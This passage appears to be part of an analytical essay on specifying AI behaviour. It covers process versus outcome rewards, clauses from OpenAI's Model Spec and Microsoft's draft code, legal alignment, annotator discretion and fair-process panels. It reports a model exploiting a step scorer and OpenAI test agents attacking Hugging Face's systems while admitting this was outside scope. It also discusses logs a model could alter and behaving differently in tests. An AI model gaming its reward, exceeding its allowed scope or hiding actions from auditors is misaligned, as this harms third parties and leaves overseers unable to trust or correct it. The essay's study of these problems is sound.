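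Later work has been less favourable to process supervision. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a model that learned to reason from rewards for right answers in the required format. Its developers also tried scoring individual steps, but steps were hard to define outside mathematics and hard to check, and the model learned to exploit the scorer. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proves that, under standard assumptions, learning from outcomes is not fundamentally harder than learning from steps, although the data needed may grow with the number of steps. Neither result shows that the reasoning will be sound, and Han and colleagues found that reasoning became less faithful after training of this kind.

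Labelling steps by hand is also expensive. *Math-Shepherd* (2023) automates it by having a model complete each partial solution several times and scoring the last step by the share of completions that reach the right answer. This reward predicts the outcome, even though it looks procedural because it is assigned to steps. Any model that continues from "5 + 12 − 4 = 13" will add the three sides and get 30, so the nonsensical step gets the highest score.

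Even human labelers who mark each step as correct or incorrect are applying an outcome standard, to one line instead of the whole solution, and they need to know the right answer for that line. A benefits office needs a different kind of requirement, such as "open the payslips before deciding". Checking this requirement doesn't take knowledge of the right answer, so a developer can reward the model for meeting it even in cases where nobody can define the right decision. The model may then learn to open files and ignore them. To prevent this, the developer could also run the model on pairs of files with different payslips and reward it for responding to the difference, but only where someone is sure that the difference matters.

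### Clauses from OpenAI and Microsoft

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) announced a new version of the company's public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI wants models to use good judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists the values that should guide this judgment: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Microsoft had published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct a month earlier. Digital Trends' *Microsoft’s new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else* reports that a model should fail a task rather than break a rule in the code.

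Neither text is a guide to how current models behave. Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026) reports that Microsoft has not yet trained any model on its draft. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not fully reflect the new Spec.

The table sorts some of the clauses described by Help Net Security, Newsroom America, Expansión (*Microsoft pone límite a sus futuros modelos de IA*, 2026), Infobae (*ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores*, 2026) and thezvi (*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*).

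| Clause | Developer | Kind | Can a log settle it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop when a person interrupts | Microsoft | procedural | yes |
| Do not restart a finished task without new authorisation | Microsoft | procedural | yes, if it records the end condition and each authorisation |
| Use only the access that the task needs | Microsoft | procedural | it shows what the model used, not what it needed |
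| Do not hide actions from auditors | Microsoft | procedural | only if the model cannot alter the log |
| Do not get round a prohibition by delegating | OpenAI | procedural | partly, with the logs of the other agents |
| Show assumptions drawn from earlier conversations | OpenAI | procedural | it shows the stated assumptions, not those left out |
| Treat side effects as real, even in what looks like a test | OpenAI | procedural | no, a tester has to compare runs |
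| Respond in proportion to the likely harm | Microsoft | outcome | no |
| Strengthen people's ability to choose for themselves | OpenAI | outcome | no |

The clause on finished tasks is easy to formalise with one more operator:

> always (end condition met → (no action *until* new authorisation))

In standard temporal logic, "p until q" requires that q eventually happens. An agent that finished its work and stopped permanently would therefore break the rule, because nobody ever authorised it again. The specifier needs "weak until", which also allows p to continue forever. InfoCom's *Η Microsoft δημοσιεύει κώδικα για ανθρώπινη εποπτεία στα μοντέλα AI* (2026) describes a planned test of a related duty: when a person interrupts a file transfer, the model must stop without undoing the completed part on its own initiative. A reviewer could also check this from a log, since undoing the transfer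 takes further tool calls.

The clause on side effects applies even if the task shows signs of being an evaluation, unless someone has explicitly told the model otherwise. A tester could check it by requiring:

> for all runs x and y: if x and y differ only in signs that the run is a test, the model takes the same actions in both

This hyperproperty is somewhat stricter than the clause.

Microsoft's rule about failing a task addresses a problem that has already occurred. During testing, OpenAI agents attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, quotes one agent that called the attack "outside intended scope" but added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue". The agent had correctly identified the limit, so stating it more clearly would probably have made little difference.

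Training may have to reward honest failure more than breaking a rule. Suppose success earns 1 point, an honest report of failure earns 0, and the developer catches one in five successes that break a rule. If a caught violation scores −1 instead of 1, breaking the rule still earns an average of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 points. The penalty has to exceed 4 points before honest failure scores higher. But an agent can also comply by failing every difficult task, so Microsoft needs its other clause, on proportion, to discourage needless refusals. Applying that clause takes as much judgment as applying any of the values OpenAI lists.

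The two approaches are more similar than their publicity suggests. thezvi argues that the new Model Spec still consists of rules of action and differs little from the old one. In one of the new Spec's cases, a user has told the model not to let her order sweets on impulse. If she later asks for a lava cake, the model should check with her first, unless she asks for it "even though I told you not to", in which case it should place the order. A monitor could enforce this rule if someone decides which messages count as an override.

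The procedural clauses in the table mainly protect the people who direct or oversee the model. If a housing agency uses the model to decide benefits, the tenant does neither, and none of these clauses entitles her to notice, a hearing or reasons. OpenAI has also made controlling and communicating side effects a user-level principle, which a user can explicitly override. This change, which thezvi regrets, matters most when the side effects fall on someone other than the user, such as the tenant.

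### The case for borrowing from law

A company could take the missing duties from the law. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, argue that AI developers should make more use of law in three ways:

- Models could follow the content of legal rules, as if they were people whom the rules bind.
- Models could use lawyers' methods for applying a rule to a situation that its authors did not foresee, such as reasoning from earlier cases.
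- Developers could use legal structures as blueprints for dealing with problems of reliability, trust and cooperation.

Kolt and colleagues' main argument is about legitimacy. Companies write the current model specifications, often with little public input, whereas laws in a democracy ideally come from open and accountable institutions. Law also has established methods for balancing competing interests and adapting old rules to new conditions. They present legal compliance as a minimum that other approaches to alignment should supplement.

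The argument is strong where a law already covers the decision. A model required to follow the social security statute, and not merely its operator's business rules, could have refused Robodebt's income averaging on that basis. But someone still has to choose which law applies. If a company in Texas runs a model on servers in Ireland to screen tenants in London, three legal systems could apply. Kolt and colleagues list further choices, including the method of interpretation and whether compliance should be probable or formally guaranteed. A statute's legitimacy does not automatically extend to a developer's decisions on these matters.

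Lawyers' methods of interpretation also depend on the institutions around them. A judge who extends a precedent too far publishes reasons, and a higher court can correct the mistake. A model that does the same may repeat the mistake in a million conversations before anyone notices. Much of what models do is lawful whichever way they do it, so the law provides methods for deciding these cases but few answers.

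### How annotators settle conflicts between principles

In the usual training method, annotators, who may be people or programs, compare two answers and pick the better one. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) calls the latitude this gives them alignment discretion. Suppose a user tells a model that she feels tired and has trouble sleeping. The model could tell her to see a doctor, reassure her, or list every illness that fits. The paper uses a similar case to show how three reasonable principles conflict: be accurate, refer people to experts, and reduce anxiety.

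A scoring model then learns from the choices through a standard formula:

> chance that annotators prefer answer 1 to answer 2 = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score 1 − score 2))

If 70% of annotators prefer the answer that sends the user to a doctor, its score should be about 0.85 higher than the other answer's. The gap would be the same whether those annotators trusted doctors or found the other answer rude, so the scores don't show why they chose it.

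To find out how annotators prioritise principles, Buyl and colleagues compared their choices with the answers each principle would favour. If the principles conflict or none of them favours either answer, the annotator has to use discretion, and a series of such choices shows which principles the annotator puts first. If the principles agree and the annotator picks the other answer, the choice looks arbitrary. In both public datasets tested, hh-rlhf and PKU-SafeRLHF, annotators had a great deal of discretion and frequently used it arbitrarily.

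Scoring models trained on these choices could closely reproduce the annotators' priorities, but language models trained on such scores did not always do so. The priorities of GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet differed significantly from those of the human annotators. All three models date from 2024, so the finding may not hold for current ones. The method also has a weakness, because a person or program must first judge which answer is, for example, more accurate. A choice that looks arbitrary may reflect a reasonable disagreement about that judgment.

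Discretion remains even when the principles are written down. Buyl and colleagues quote Anthropic's account of training Claude on a written constitution, in which each comparison used one principle drawn from the list. Suppose three of the four principles on a list are different wordings of "be cautious" and the fourth is "respect the user's choice". If each principle is equally likely to be drawn, caution will be the criterion in about three-quarters of the comparisons, although nobody chose to give it three times the weight.

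A procedural rule could help here by requiring annotators to record which principle decided each choice. The developer could then apply Horty's test for precedents to these records. An annotator who prefers the referral because expertise outweighs calm, and later prefers reassurance because calm outweighs expertise, has contradicted the first choice. The developer can find this contradiction without knowing which answer is better. But as with precedents, an annotator could avoid contradiction by naming a new consideration every time.

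### Can a fair process replace agreement on values?

Someone must still decide how readily the model should advise tired users to see a doctor. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 such users have a serious illness, and the developer can choose between two policies.

| Policy | Users told to see a doctor | Seriously ill users among them |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 2,000 | 90 of 100 |
| Relaxed | 300 | 60 of 100 |

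The cautious policy reaches 30 more ill people but requires 1,700 more visits, or about 57 for each additional ill person reached. People will disagree about whether this is worth it, even if they accept all the figures.

One response, which Großmann attributes to Gabriel and Keeling (2025), is to accept that people hold different values and align AI with principles that a fair process produces. A panel of users could vote, and those who lost would have some reason to accept the result. Großmann finds this more plausible than assuming one correct set of values, but objects that it moves the problem to defining a fair process. For example, if 60 of 100 panel members prefer the cautious policy, a majority vote adopts it for everyone. A procedure that gives each member an equal share of the decision would follow the relaxed policy in 40% of conversations, so two users with the same complaint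 could get different advice by chance. The objection is correct, but as with the burden of proof in benefit cases, people who disagree about the result may still agree on a procedure.

Unequal information and power are harder to deal with. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) traces misalignment to three sources: a badly specified objective, unequal information, and the question of whose interests count. Reducing one does not necessarily reduce the others. In predictive policing, for example, the communities that the software affects most have the least opportunity to correct it.

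Suppose that 3,000 of the tired users cannot afford a doctor, and that they are ill as often as everyone else. The cautious policy then tells 600 of them to see a doctor, and none of them go. Because 27 of those 600 are seriously ill, the policy gets 63 seriously ill people to a doctor instead of 90. A panel of insured people who saw only the first table might never ask whether users can afford a doctor, and the developer, which holds the conversation logs, might have no reason to tell them that some can't.

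LaCroix still favours ongoing institutions through which affected people can contest how a system works. Some of the remedies in this example are themselves procedural: disclosing the figures for each group, giving uninsured users seats on the panel, and letting them reopen the decision. A log can show whether the developer did these things. Such rules cannot give the developer a reason to follow the panel's decision when doing so costs money, so someone outside the company would have to be able to enforce it.

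The third position treats procedure as a substitute for checking substance. According to *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, courts came to review records and reasons because they could not check the substance of expert decisions, and the procedural requirements accumulated. A recent revision of the American limit on fine particles in the air took three years and a 200-page preamble to change one number. Nicholas Caputo, who wrote the article and is also a lead author of *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, raises the more speculative possibility that alignment and interpretability research will eventually let overseers verify substance directly. If so, they would need fewer procedural substitutes.

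If a developer could prove that its model aims to find as many serious illnesses as possible with a given number of visits, overseers would no longer need much of the evidence they now collect to decide whether to trust it. They would still need the panel to decide how many visits to allow. The model would still have to ask this user questions to learn that she has a newborn baby, which might explain her tiredness. Verification could therefore replace the procedures that serve as evidence of good aims, but not those that gather facts or settle contested standards.

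Such a proof may also be a long way off. Großmann cites results showing that no general method can decide whether an arbitrary program has a given alignment property, and that a finite number of observations cannot certify one for an unlimited range of inputs. These are worst-case results, so a narrow objective in a restricted system may be easier to verify. Until such a proof exists, an overseer can't infer bad aims from a bad result alone. If a user follows the relaxed policy's advice and turns out to be ill, the model may still have done what the panel wanted. Großmann compares this with negligence law, which judges an action by what the person could have known at the time.

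*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* also contains a proposal that overseers could use now. When an agency updates an AI system so much that the update amounts to changing the rule it applies, the agency should have to go through a new process. For the health model, the rule might be:

> always (release of a materially changed model → once before the panel approves the change)

A developer could define "materially" as a change of more than five percentage points in the share of tired users whom the model advises to see a doctor, measured on a fixed set of test conversations. Three updates that each lowered the share by four points would then take it from 20% to 8% without the panel meeting, unless the rule compares each new version with the last one the panel approved.
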